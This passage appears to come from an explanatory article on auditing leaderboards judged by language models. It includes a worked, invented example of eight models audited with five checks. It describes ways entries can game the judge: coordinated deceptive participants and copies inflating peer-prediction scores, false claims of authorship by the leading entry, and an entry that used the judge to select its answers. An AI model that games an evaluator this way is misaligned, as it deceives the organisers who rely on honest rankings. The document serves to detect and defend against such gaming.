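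Honesty is provably a participant's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that the experts report their probabilities faithfully, and that participants and experts share beliefs about how likely different answers are. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same varied population. Neither theorem covers participants who coordinate.

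In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Copies would probably be worse, although Qiu and colleagues did not test them. An exact copy makes the original answer almost perfectly predictable. Suppose an honest answer improves the log-probability of another participant's answer by 20, while an exact copy improves it by 295. Among eight participants, two of them clones, each honest participant averages 20, but each clone averages (295 + 6 × 20)/7, or about 59. An organiser would have to remove duplicates before scoring, and lightly reworded copies might still gain an advantage. Two null entries with the same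 text could also raise each other's scores this way.

### An audit of an eight-model ranking

Suppose an organiser ranks eight models, A to H, on 300 questions (all numbers here are invented). A model judge compares every pair in both orders, with names hidden, which takes 16,800 calls. The Bradley–Terry scores are 1.30, 0.75, 0.65, 0.45, 0.05, −0.45, −1.05 and −1.70. Before publishing, the organiser decides what would count as a pass and then runs five checks.

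| Check | A result that passes | A result that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor: 400 calls repeated unchanged | 48 verdicts change | 120 verdicts change |
| Label swap: the same 400, with one answer claiming to be by A | 54 change, 29 towards the claim and 25 away | 92 change, 74 towards the claim and 18 away |
| Null entry: A's answers shuffled among the questions | Last of nine, winning 3% against H | Seventh of nine, winning 68% against H |
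| Planted copy: D's answers reworded | Stays fourth, beats D on 106 questions and loses on 94 | Rises to second, beats D on 128 questions and loses on 72 |
| Human check: people compare A and B on 200 questions | They prefer A on 120 | They prefer A on 88 |

The noise floor is 12% in the passing case. The organiser also runs 300 control pairs of identical answers, for which the judge should pick no winner. A floor of 30% would hide all but the largest effects in the next check, though it would not prove that anyone could cheat.

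In the passing case, swapping the label shifts a net 4 of 400 verdicts, or 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval about −2.6 to +4.6). Even at the upper end, the label would add only 0.18 to an evenly matched participant's score, far less than A's lead of 0.55 over B. In the failing case, the net shift is 14 points, which would add about 0.58, so B could take first place by claiming that A had written its answers. The organiser would have to remove all such claims and judge the affected answers again.

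In the failing case, the null entry ranks above both G and H even though its answers are to the wrong questions. The ranking then needs to be redone with a new prompt or a new judge.

To test the planted copy, the organiser first runs an exact copy of D as a control. The judge also compares the reworded copy directly with D, and declares a tie on 100 of the 300 questions. The reworded copy must win at least 115 of the other 200 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 128 wins, it is about 0.38 stronger than D, enough to rank above C and B. The organiser can then rewrite all the participants' answers in one style to see whether the order changes.

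These four checks need about 15,000 more calls, nearly as many as the ranking itself. At the prices Soumik reports for judging a pair in both orders, they would cost roughly $7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The human check is the most expensive per comparison, so it covers only the top entries. Its graders must be able to tell whether the answers are correct, and they work without seeing the entries' names or the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge's scores imply that A beats B 63% of the time. If people prefer A on 120 of 200 questions (60%, with a confidence interval from 53% to 67%), their verdicts support A's first place. If they prefer A on only 88 (44%), the judge has overrated A against B by about 19 percentage points. One possible reason is that A used the judge to choose its answers, as one entry did in the TREC 2024 contest. The organiser should then withhold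 A's place until further human verdicts settle it.

Even if the ranking passed every check, second place would remain uncertain. B leads C by 0.10, which means B wins 52.5% of their comparisons, and the label swap could not rule out an effect larger than that. People would need to judge about 3,100 comparisons to have a good chance of confirming so small a lead, so the organiser should publish B and C as tied.
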